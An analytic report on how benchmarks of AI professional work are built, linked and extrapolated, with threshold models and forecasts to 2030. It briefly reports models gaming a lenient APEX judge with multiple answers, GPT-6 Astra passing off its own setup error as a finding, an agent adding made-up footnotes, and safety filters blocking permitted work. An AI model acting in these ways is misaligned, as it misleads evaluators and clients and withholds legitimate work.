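Most of the progress in percentage points came early, while progress in log-odds was fastest in the last ten months. But Fable 5 failed only about 16 tasks, and this close to the maximum score, a few tasks can change the log-odds a lot. Halving those failures would add another 0.7, almost as much as the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

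Starting from GPT-3.5-turbo's 31.3% also exaggerates the rise. GPT-4, released the same month in early 2023, scores 57% on the corrected test. The 43% that GPT-4 scored in the original 2024 study isn't comparable to Fable 5's 98%, because some of the old answer keys were wrong. When Styles and Miller ran GPT-4 on both versions, the corrections alone raised its score from 49% to 57%.

The tasks and answers have been on the public internet since 2024, so later models may have seen them in training. Styles and Miller therefore treat the trend as an upper bound on real progress.

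Other early tests used longer assignments. TheAgentCompany, from late 2024, gives a model the work of an employee at a simulated software firm. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) groups it with GDPval as a test of finished deliverables, and criticises such tests because each task ends once the goal is met. Its own tasks involve running an online business, where early decisions affect later ones. New tests can thus be harder because they cover a different kind of work, as well as because they use harder examples of the same kind.

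### APEX-Agents, January to October 2026

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It comes from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tests and also sells training data. Teams of professionals acted out client projects for five to ten days, producing an average of 166 files per project. The test's tasks draw on those files. In one, the AI has to work out a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a valuation model and a set of annual accounts.

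The original version had 480 tasks, which professionals expected to take one to two hours each. Only 58 of them required the model to produce a file, and the rest needed just a written reply. An AI judge checked each answer against about four criteria, and the answer had to meet all of them to pass.

The professionals who wrote the tasks could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then make the tasks harder in response. Those three models all scored about 18% in January 2026. The writers had not used the two leading models, Gemini 3 Flash (24.0%) and GPT-5.2 (23.0%). The two leaders may have been better, but the writers may also have filtered out tasks that suited the other three.

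By July, some models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. This worked because the judge checked only whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the reply. In response, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) made the judge stricter in September, in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. They also cut the test to 240 tasks and added missing information to the files, which raised scores overall.

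Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version at launch with 68.6%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% by late September, and Mercor's *APEX newsletter* listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% in October.

The rise from 24.0% to 82.4% therefore spans two versions of the test. Mercor's older listing, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, gives a rough idea of how much the revision contributed. On the original tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.7% in banking and 65.4% in consulting. In law it fell outside the top three, where third place scored 66.5%, so its average across the three fields was at most 62.5%. The revision seems to have added at least six points to its score, although the margin of error on the new score alone is about five points either way. If the older listing gave partial credit, as Mercor's main ranking did at the time, the revision added more. Even so, better models probably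 account for most of the 58-point rise.

### Agents' Last Exam, June to November 2026

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of California, Berkeley, collects projects that experts had already completed in 55 fields of computer-based work, from financial reporting to brain imaging. Many tasks require professional software, such as Adobe After Effects for visual effects or Siemens NX for engineering design. Each task must have a result that can be checked against something definite, which excludes most open-ended creative work.

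Programs do most of the grading by comparing the model's files with a hidden reference solution. When a program cannot check the work, an AI judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions, such as questions about a video clip. A task passes only if it earns full credit.

Sun and colleagues publicly released about a tenth of the collection's 1,490 tasks and sorted them into three overlapping tiers. The last column below gives the best scores on these tasks from Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam*, where Claude Opus 5.5 led every tier.

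| Tier | Tasks | How the authors chose them | Best score, June 2026 | Best score, archived leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | Current models can do part of the work | 38.1% | 53.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | At least one task from every field | 23.6% | 32.7% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | Most models pass none | 2.6% | 15.8% |
| All public tasks | 152 | – | 24.0% | 38.2% |

The paper's abstract emphasises that models passed less than 1% of the hardest tier on average. That result follows largely from the tier's definition. The later rise from one to six passes out of 38 tasks is more informative, although it is small.

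Scores rose quickly, and Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 30.6% on the full public set by July. But some of the increase since June came from running the same models differently. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Claude Code both times, scored 15.8% in the paper and 27% on the archived leaderboard, where its run cost about twice as much. Using that later score reduces Opus 5.5's lead over the best older model from the 14 points suggested by the table to about 11.

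### GDPx, November 2026

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, launched GDPx on November 2, 2026. Fourteen specialist companies helped write its 206 tasks, according to SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*. The tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance, law and software engineering.

For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields in which they expect advanced AI to earn the most money, and left out government, real estate and insurance. They describe the difficulty of writing fair tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. The top score is 12%, so they did succeed in making the test hard.

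Nearly every model scored zero on the finance and law tasks in GDPx. Opus 5.5 was among the leaders on that test, and in September it had passed 73.5% of the tasks in APEX-Agents, which come from banking, consulting and law. Its results on the two tests differ so much because the tasks are very different.

Safety filters, rather than a lack of ability, caused some of the failures on GDPx. The filters on Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sometimes block work on cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, which lowered the models' overall scores. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by November 26, but three weeks of results are too few to establish a trend.

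### What the level of a score means

Gemini 4 Argon's autumn 2026 results show how much a score depends on the tasks chosen. The APEX-Agents figure comes from Mercor, and the others come from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which also lists results from other tests.

| Test | Kind of work | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Banking, consulting and law | 82.4% |
| SnorkelLegal | Law | 46.0% |
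| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 55 fields | 40.2% |
| WorkplaceAgents | General professional work | 21.2% |
| SnorkelRevOps | Sales and revenue operations | 18.4% |

A forecaster who took any one of these scores as the share of professional work that AI can do would get an answer between 18% and 82%. The people who wrote the tasks largely determined where in that range each score fell. Neither low scores on new tests nor high scores on old ones are therefore strong evidence of how soon automation will come.

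Measuring the rate of progress requires testing successive models on the same tasks, but any one test works for only a limited time. Early models fail almost everything on a hard test, and later models pass almost everything on an easy one, so scores near either end of the scale change little. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of tests can measure all past models.

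### Linking one test to another

A longer trend requires a way to put scores from different tests on one scale. Exam boards have a similar problem when they compare results from different years. A simple approach assumes that a model's success rate p depends only on its ability a and the test's difficulty d:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

When researchers run the same model on two tests, the difference between its scores in log-odds gives the difference in the tests' difficulty, because the model's ability cancels out. They can average this difference over several models and use it to convert another model's score on one test into an estimated score on the other.

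The two versions of Agents' Last Exam allow a trial of this method. The newer one has 122 public tasks, and at least four models have taken both with broadly similar settings:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 1.1 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 43.4% | +0.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 42.6% | +0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 30.3% | −0.01 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.3% | 35.2% | +0.32 |

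On average, version 1.1 is easier by 0.22. GPT-6.2 Astra led it in late November with 47.5%, which converts to about 42% on version 1. But the size of the correction varies among the four models. The smallest change in the table would give 48% and the largest 39%. Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on version 1, so the improvement since then could be anywhere from one to ten points.

The method also assumes that both tests measure the same ability, in which case models should rank in roughly the same order on each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on WorkBench, at 95.5% and 94.9%, but on the archived Agents' Last Exam leaderboard Gemini scored 16.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 26.6%. Linking the tests through Gemini would therefore make Agents' Last Exam look harder relative to WorkBench than linking them through GPT-5.5 would. Saturation makes this problem worse, because two models that both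 pass about 95% of WorkBench's tasks can differ in ability with almost no difference in score.

Scores of zero are even less useful because their log-odds are minus infinity. The finance and law tasks in GDPx therefore can't be linked to anything until some model passes a few of them.

The model also has to run with the same settings on both tests. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 30.3% on version 1 of Agents' Last Exam and 5.7% on version 1.1, where Snorkel AI ran it with reasoning switched off. Including it in the table would have reversed the conclusion by making the newer version look harder. A model trained on tasks resembling one of the tests would distort the comparison in a similar way.

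One could compare WorkBench and GDPx indirectly through Agents' Last Exam, since GPT-5.5 has scores on both WorkBench and Agents' Last Exam, and Opus 5.5 has scores on both Agents' Last Exam and GDPx. Each of these two steps would add error, and the first would start from WorkBench scores near the maximum.

Another option is to describe tasks independently of how models perform on them. The nonprofit evaluator METR uses the time that skilled people need to complete them. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. Results from both collections are in hours of human work, so they can share a scale if human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for AI.

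## How a pass mark turns steady improvement into sudden gains

A test that counts only acceptable work gives no credit for a deliverable that falls just short. AI work can therefore improve over several model generations with little effect on the score. Then, as typical deliverables get close to the pass mark, the score can rise quickly even though the work is improving no faster than before.

### Quality, spread and the bar

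Suppose graders could give every deliverable a quality score. An AI system's scores would vary, because some tasks are harder than others and because the same system does better on some attempts than on others. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s (the "spread"), and clients accept anything that scores at least c, then:

pass rate = Φ((m − c) / s)

The fraction in brackets is how far the average deliverable is above the bar, measured in spreads, so it is negative when the average is below the bar. Φ converts that distance into the share of deliverables that pass, which is 50% when the average is at the bar.

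In the table, the first generation of AI has an average quality of 50, and each later generation adds 5 points. The third column has a bar of 70 and a spread of 10, so the first generation starts two spreads below the bar. Each of the last two columns changes one of these numbers.

| Generation | Average quality | Bar 70, spread 10 | Higher bar (80) | Narrower spread (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
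| 2 | 55 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 60 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 65 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 70 | 50% | 15.9% | 50% |
| 6 | 75 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 84.1% |
| 7 | 80 | 84.1% | 50% | 97.7% |

Quality rises by the same amount each generation, but the pass rate in the third column rises 4 points between the first two generations and 19 between the fourth and fifth. Extending a straight line through generations two and three gives about 53% for generation seven, far below the actual 84%. Extending one through generations five and six gives an impossible 107% for generation eight. Log-odds rise much more evenly, by 0.8 to 1.1 per generation.

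Raising the pass mark by one spread delays every pass rate by two generations without changing the shape of the curve. Narrowing the spread makes the pass rate rise more abruptly around 50%, but doesn't change when it reaches 50%. Halving the spread, for example, shortens the rise from 2.3% to 97.7% from eight generations to four.

How sudden the gains are therefore depends partly on how similar the tasks are. Versions of one routine task, such as making a standard chart, may be about equally hard, so AI could go from failing most of them to passing most within one or two model generations. The tasks of a whole occupation differ more, so the pass rate across them would rise more slowly.

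The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to about 16%. In the threshold model, this means average quality rose from about two standard deviations below the pass mark to about one, and another improvement of the same size would bring the rate to 50%. However, a better test setup produced some of the first improvement, and the quality of real work may not follow a bell curve. For example, if a tenth of deliverables fail because a file is corrupt or a safety filter blocks the work, the pass rate can't exceed 90%, however good the rest become.

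A pass rate alone doesn't show which of the three numbers has changed. A rise from 16% to 31% could come from better average work or a lower bar. It could also happen if average quality stayed the same but quality varied twice as much from one piece of work to the next, since more pieces would then be good enough by chance.

The basic result holds even if scores don't follow a bell curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines a pass rate as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold, and points out that this probability can change sharply while the scores change smoothly.

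### Work that must meet every requirement

Sudden gains can also occur without any overall quality score. Suppose a client has a list of n requirements and rejects a deliverable that misses even one. If an AI system meets each requirement with probability p, and a failure on one makes failure on the others no more likely, the pass rate is pⁿ. With 20 requirements:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
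|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Raising the rubric score from 95% to 99% more than doubles the share of usable deliverables, while the much larger rise from 65% to 80% still leaves almost every deliverable failing.

In practice, failures tend to cluster. In the earlier example of a report on electric delivery vans, the wrong market size also made the forecast wrong, so one mistake caused the report to fail two requirements. Some tasks are also harder than others in every respect. The next table shows how clustering changes the result. In the middle row, half of the tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failing each requirement, and half are hard, with a 9% chance. The average chance of meeting a requirement is still 95%. To reach an average of 99%, both failure rates fall to a fifth of their original level.

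| Pattern of failures | Pass rate at a 95% average | Pass rate at a 99% average |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | 82% |
| Half of the tasks harder | 48% | 83% |
| A deliverable meets all requirements or none | 95% | 99% |

When failures cluster, they fall on fewer deliverables, so the pass rate is higher for a given rubric score. Clustering also shrinks the later gain in the pass rate, from 46 points when failures are independent to four when they are completely clustered.

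A system with a limited budget might show the opposite pattern, finishing 19 of the 20 parts of every job and always running out of time for the last one. Its rubric score would be 95%, but no client would get a complete deliverable.

Results on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of 91 office tasks, suggest that real failures cluster in particular tasks. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, no model scored above 50% on 31 of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 completed 3% of tasks in full. If each task had 20 independent requirements, a model would have to meet about 84% of them to do that, but even the later Fable 5.2 averaged only 66%. The same argument holds for any number of requirements from nine up. Assuming independence therefore probably underestimates how many deliverables pass at a given rubric score and exaggerates how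 suddenly the rest will follow.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its staff's work to the standard it expects of employees. It began in February 2026 with three tasks from researcher Anson Ho's job, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026). A task counted as done only if Ho would use the result in practice, and AI failed all three.

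Some failures looked good at first. Claude Code built a working website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters, but many of its predictions were far from the original model's, and it lacked a feature for comparing scenarios. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text of an article into a publishing platform, but then added made-up footnotes. Ho gave each task a 5% to 10% chance of being solved by the end of 2026, and expected that chance to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task.

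A larger test followed in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Six models each received a workspace, a Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee would. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

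In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% on a task would mean that Epoch could safely hand it over to AI. None of the work scored 100%, and a manager would have rejected every deliverable or sent it back for revision.

Two examples show what was missing. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart so crowded that readers would have struggled to find its main point. A human designer made a simple chart from the same brief.

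Hong and colleagues warn that a 65% score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may have met the easier requirements first. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. If the remaining 35% of items are harder, the rubric score will rise more slowly from here. Under the threshold model, though, a pass rate of zero is weak evidence that success is far away. A system that would pass 20% of similar tasks would still fail all 11 about 9% of the time.

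Epoch had also removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because AI could already do it. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. If the 11 tasks exclude the chart, including it would probably have given Fable 5.1 one success in 12. Removing such tasks keeps the number of successes near zero even as AI takes over more of Epoch's work.

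In November, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the group's general measure of AI ability. The result rules out full automation of these tasks by the models tested, but it doesn't show how much their work had improved since October. The average quality of that work could have moved much closer to the standard without meeting it on any task.

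### Whether the jumps are real

Researchers have argued since 2022 about a similar pattern in language models. Multi-step reasoning and some coding skills seemed to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly above a certain size. Wei and colleagues called these "emergent abilities", as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these leaps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a test counts a sum as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets steadily better at each digit will seem to learn arithmetic all at once. The same calculation applies to a deliverable with 20 requirements. When Schaeffer and his colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, such as the probability that a model gives to the correct text, most of the sudden jumps became smooth curves. According to *Evidence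 of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they still accepted that some jumps could be genuine.

Researchers have also deliberately produced apparent leaps in image-processing networks, which shows that the choice of experiment can create the effect. This doesn't show that every reported leap has that cause.

One objection is that their test for a leap was too strict. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, points out that the test required the full range of scores to be more than 100 times the median difference between consecutive scores. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not qualify, although most people would call the last step a jump. Their range is 85 percentage points and the median step is 10, a ratio of only 8.5.

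Other researchers found abrupt changes even with continuous scores:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. The models improved noticeably only after their error at predicting text fell below a certain level. This happened whether the researchers measured correct answers, the probability given to the correct answer, or the squared error of the model's probabilities.
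- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, starting from different random settings. The results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly, even when the researchers used a continuous score for the model's worst error within an answer.
- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reported that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time during its experiments.

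*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learned it. That fits the evidence better than a claim that all jumps are real or that none are. But exam questions and sums differ greatly from finished professional work, so these experiments can't settle whether the quality of a legal draft or an animation improves smoothly.

For someone paying for work, all-or-nothing scoring is often realistic. A client can either use a set of accounts or has to reject it, and steady improvement in rejected accounts is worth little. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a model's underlying ability improves steadily, the amount of work that clients accept could still jump. Hong and colleagues expect this to happen one task at a time, with people handing over each task as AI reaches the human standard. They expect a much larger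 economic effect as more tasks reach that standard.

The dispute matters more for how much warning forecasters would get. If underlying quality improves smoothly, they could predict a jump by tracking rubric scores or by asking graders how far each rejected deliverable fell short. If some abilities appear abruptly, partial scores might barely move until AI learned a missing skill, such as noticing that its own setup had caused a strange result. Forecasters would then have less reason to trust either a late date based on slow progress or a precise early date based on a smooth curve.

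### Whether the bar stays fixed

The threshold model assumes that clients accept everything above a fixed bar and reject everything below it. In practice, a client might fix a deliverable that is nearly good enough. Suppose that work scoring between 60 and 70 is worth repairing, while the bar for accepting it unchanged stays at 70 and the spread at 10:

| Average quality | Rejected | Repaired | Accepted unchanged |
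|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84.1% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| 60 | 50% | 34.1% | 15.9% |
| 70 | 15.9% | 34.1% | 50% |
| 80 | 2.3% | 13.6% | 84.1% |

When the average score is 60, clients accept only 16% of the work unchanged but can use half of it, either unchanged or after repairs. AI therefore becomes useful earlier and more gradually than the pass rate suggests. Repaired work counts as assistance, not end-to-end completion. The need for repairs grows at first, then shrinks as more work passes unchanged.

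Repairing AI work isn't always worthwhile. In Epoch's February test, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of feedback on an article, with about 40 comments. The revised draft added graphs and links but had new problems, and so many small errors remained that Ho would rather have started again.

Checking also takes time, even when the draft turns out to be useless. Suppose a report takes seven hours to write without AI, while checking an AI draft takes two hours and repairing a usable one takes another three. Each usable draft saves two hours. But if half the drafts are beyond repair, the average time is 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 7 hours, and the client saves nothing. The client also has to notice the errors. Someone who read only the conclusions of GPT-6 Astra's experiment could have accepted a false finding.

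The bar could also rise. Once any business can get a decent logo for a few dollars, a decent logo may no longer help it stand out, and clients may ask for more. Professionals who use AI may also deliver better work, which would make unaided AI work look worse by comparison. If the bar in the original example rose by 2.5 points per generation while quality rose by 5, AI would need eight more generations to reach a 50% pass rate, instead of four. With a new generation every six months, that would take four years instead of two. If the bar rose as fast as quality, the pass rate would stay at 2.3%.

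Low prices could instead lower the bar. A client who would reject a flawed video from a $200 freelancer might accept the same video for $5, especially if it arrived within an hour. Clients are more likely to accept flaws in an internal presentation than in a bridge design or a court filing, where a hidden mistake could cost far more than they saved.

Neither of the main tests of acceptable work can show whether such changes are happening. The Remote Labor Index compares AI work with deliverables that freelancers have already finished, and Epoch judges AI work by the standard it sets for its own staff. A forecaster who extrapolates from scores on these tests can estimate when AI will meet those standards, but would need separate evidence about what clients will accept by then.

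## Whether gains come gradually across all tasks or suddenly on some

A pass mark can produce a sudden jump on one kind of task, but an occupation contains many kinds. AI could reach the mark slowly on all of them or on one group at a time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls the first pattern a "rising tide", in which success rates rise a little almost everywhere. It calls the second a "crashing wave", in which AI goes quickly from failure to success on a narrow set of tasks while the rest barely change. The researchers, from MIT FutureTech, asked thousands of workers to rate AI answers and concluded that progress looks like a rising tide.

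### Steep and flat slopes

The study sorts tasks by how long they take a person. The success-duration slope, which is how fast a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, determines whether gains come gradually across all tasks or suddenly on some.

A steep slope would make sense if long tasks were chains of steps that must all succeed, just as a deliverable may have to meet every requirement. Cutting the error rate from one step in 100 to one in 1,000 would raise the success rate on a 1,000-step task from almost zero to 37%, but on a 10-step task only from 90% to 99%.

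The next table compares two hypothetical models under each slope. The new model has the same chance of success as the old one on tasks ten times as long. The flat slope comes from the MIT survey, and the steep slope is about 15 times as large.

| Time a person needs | Steep slope, old model | Steep slope, new model | Flat slope, old model | Flat slope, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 98% | 99.97% | 57% | 63% |
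| 1 hour | 50% | 98% | 50% | 57% |
| 10 hours | 2% | 50% | 43% | 50% |
| 100 hours | 0.03% | 2% | 37% | 43% |

With the steep slope, one improvement would take AI from almost always failing at ten-hour tasks to succeeding half the time, and a second improvement of the same size would bring it to 98%. Each of these improvements would raise the success rate by seven percentage points with the flat slope.

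In tests on software work, success rates have dropped steeply as tasks get longer. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of METR's tasks that take people one to two hours but none that take two to four hours, though it cautions against drawing large conclusions from 14 samples.

### How the survey worked

Mertens and colleagues started from the 18,786 task statements in an earlier release of O*NET. They asked GPT-4 to estimate which tasks a worker could do in at least 10% less time with a text-only language model, and kept those tasks, 63% of the total. GPT-5 then wrote short examples of each task and checked that a model could answer them in text without further information.

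One example task, which takes a person about five minutes, is to prepare three restaurant bills for a table of five, with a happy-hour discount, two tax rates and a gift card. Another, which takes about a week, is to design a nine-month programme to train future managers at a manufacturer.

The researchers gave the examples to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, with the same instructions and a 700-word limit for every model. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, then rated five models' answers to the same example. The researchers did not tell them that AI had written the answers.

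Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would probably judge it. A score of 1 to 3 means someone would have to redo much or all of the work, and 4 to 6 means the answer is useful after editing. A 7 is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 matches an average worker, and a 9 is better than that. The main results count a 7 or more as success, so the survey has an acceptance bar, like the Remote Labor Index.

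The team excluded about 35% of the data because of failed attention checks, implausible time estimates and similar problems. Data collection began in September 2025 and was still continuing when they revised the paper in July 2026. By then the team had 60,845 usable ratings on 6,648 O*NET tasks.

### What the raters accepted

The projections in the last column cover only frontier models, while the overall results also include small and old ones such as Llama 2 7B.

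| Standard | Score needed | All 41 models | Frontier models by 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 7 | 60.0% | 88–97% |
| Average worker | 8 | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than average | 9 | 27.0% | 78–91% |

The frontier group did better than the whole pool. On tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, its success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The best single model may have scored higher, because Mertens and colleagues use "frontier" loosely. Their late-2025 group has ten models, including GPT-5 mini and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

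When raters found an answer usable, they gave it the top score 45% of the time. The models may have outperformed average workers that often, or the raters may have been generous. Unlike the graders for GDPval, the raters had no human answer to compare with.

The fitted curve for all models at the lowest passing standard is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

Here p is the success rate and T is the time a person needs, in minutes. The slope of −0.27 means that making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. The fitted success rate is 69% for a six-minute task, 63% for an hour, 57% for ten hours and 50% for a hundred hours. Adjusting for differences between raters, models and occupations flattened the slope further, to between −0.17 and −0.25.

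Mertens and colleagues suggest one way to explain such a slope. If the number of critical steps in a task grows in proportion to T^γ, and the number of steps a model completes before its first fatal mistake has a spread of σ on a logarithmic scale, the slope is −γ/σ. A flat slope could therefore mean that long tasks contain few extra steps that depend on one another, or that models get much further on some attempts than on others, which is the wide spread that made gains gradual in the threshold model.

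### Newer models and larger models

The survey can separate two kinds of progress because it includes models of different ages and sizes. The gains below follow from the curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted to each group:

| Time a person needs | Gain from newer models (2025 compared with 2023–24) | Gain from larger models (over 100 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 7.7 points | 9.9 points |
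| 1 hour | 8.6 points | 8.6 points |
| 8 hours | 9.1 points | 7.1 points |
| 40 hours | 9.4 points | 5.6 points |

Measured in log-odds of success, newer models improved by almost the same amount on tasks of every length, which is the main evidence that gains come gradually across all tasks. Larger models had their biggest advantage on short tasks. Mertens and colleagues call the advantage on long tasks modest, but it was still more than half as large on 40-hour tasks as on five-minute ones.

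The size comparison is also less certain than the age comparison. Developers often don't publish how many parameters (adjustable values) their models have, and the researchers classed some proprietary models as large because they were among the most capable.

This difference matters for forecasts if future progress comes mainly from making models bigger, because performance on long tasks would then improve more slowly than the trend between model generations suggests.

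### The projection to 2030

To project the trend, Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to the frontier group with an extra term for release date:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(T) + 0.411 × R

R is the number of years from the start of 2023 to a model's release. Each additional year multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. For a 1.5-hour task, the equation gives a 60% chance of success for a model released in May 2024, 71% for one released in August 2025 and 94% for one released at the start of 2030.

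The projection assumes that log-odds keep rising at the same pace, which extends 15 months of data more than four years into the future. It also assumes that the slope stays the same, which has some support because the researchers found no significant change in the slope over time. The survey includes no models newer than August 2025, so it can't show whether models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5 stayed on the trend.

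The shape of the curve is uncertain too. The researchers got similar results with a different formula, but they warn that other choices could change the dates for very high success rates. METR's data has the same problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four reasonable curves fit past results equally well but give very different forecasts.

Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because they see several reasons progress could slow. Developers have already increased computing power by several orders of magnitude, and continuing at that pace may cost too much. Improvements in algorithms may be slowing, and chips may run into physical limits. But progress could also speed up, for example if AI does more of the research behind new models, so the projection is better understood as a fast scenario than as a strict limit.

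METR notes that tasks where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot may need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. For three-hour tasks, the success rate predicted by the equation reaches 98% in early 2033, about four years after it reaches 90%.

### Why press reports give different figures

Most press coverage followed the first version of the paper, from April 2026:

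| | First version, as reported in April | Revision, July |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | More than 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Success rate in 2024 | About 50% | About 60% on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Success rate in late 2025 | About 65% | Above 70% on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Projection | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) presented the rise from 50% to 65% as applying to text-based tasks in general. The study's revised version still includes a passage that gives the 50% figure for tasks that take people three hours. Its new equation puts frontier models at about 58% on such tasks in mid-2024 and 69% in late 2025, so the revision raised the earlier figure more than the later one.

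The researchers planned to cover more than 11,000 tasks, but Fortune (2026) reported that they had tested models on that many. With five ratings for each example, 17,000 ratings could have covered at most about 3,400 tasks.

The forecast hardly changed. The first version put tasks of a few hours close to 90% in 2029, and the revised equation also gives 90% for three-hour tasks at the start of 2029. The new headline range is higher mainly because it refers to a later date.

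Some older figures still appear. The main text of the revised paper still contains the 2029 projection and estimates that failure rates halve every 2.4 to 3.2 years, whereas the introduction says 2.2 to 2.8 years. The coefficients in the appendix match the introduction. Murray's August article from MIT's business school, *How will AI automation hit*, gives the new overall results but keeps a success rate of more than 70% for installation and repair work, which the revision puts at 69%.

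### Whether progress is as smooth as it looks

The 700-word limit may explain part of the flat slope. A person might spend a week designing the management training programme, with interviews, budgets and a long written plan, but the model only had to produce a page or two. Another task, which takes about four hours, was to make a presentation of 10 to 12 slides, but the model could answer only in text. If long tasks require little more output than short ones, models will do almost as well on them.

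One of the paper's examples shows that such answers can leave out part of the work. The task was to design a training session on new computer accounts, including a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. The answer the researchers present as good has a detailed timetable, but it only tells the trainer to share links to a guide and a quiz. A manager might accept this as a plan, though someone would still have to write the guide and the quiz.

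The prompts also contain everything the model needs. In ordinary work, the facts may be spread over emails and spreadsheets, and an early mistake can carry through to every later file. Discussing METR's results, Epoch AI similarly asked why people still write so many of their own emails if AI can do many hour-long tasks. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their survey leaves out editing files, using software and exchanges with other people. Gains could come suddenly when models learn skills like these. A model that can't operate a 3D program fails every project that requires one, and many of those projects could become possible soon after it learns.

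The task selection excluded much of the work where such a jump could occur. GPT-4 had already screened out tasks for which it rated language models as being of little use, and GPT-5 screened out examples that needed anything other than text. Most of the remaining tasks had predicted success rates between 40% and 70%, which is too high for a jump from almost certain failure to almost certain success.

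Inaccurate ratings would also make progress look smoother. The raters had to guess what a manager would accept, and they didn't have to use the work. Random errors in yes-or-no judgments pull success rates toward the middle, although Mertens and colleagues expected rating errors to add noise without much bias. If raters misjudged 20% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a real rise from 10% to 90% would appear as 26% to 74%. Even a perfect model would score only 80%, well below the projection for 2030.

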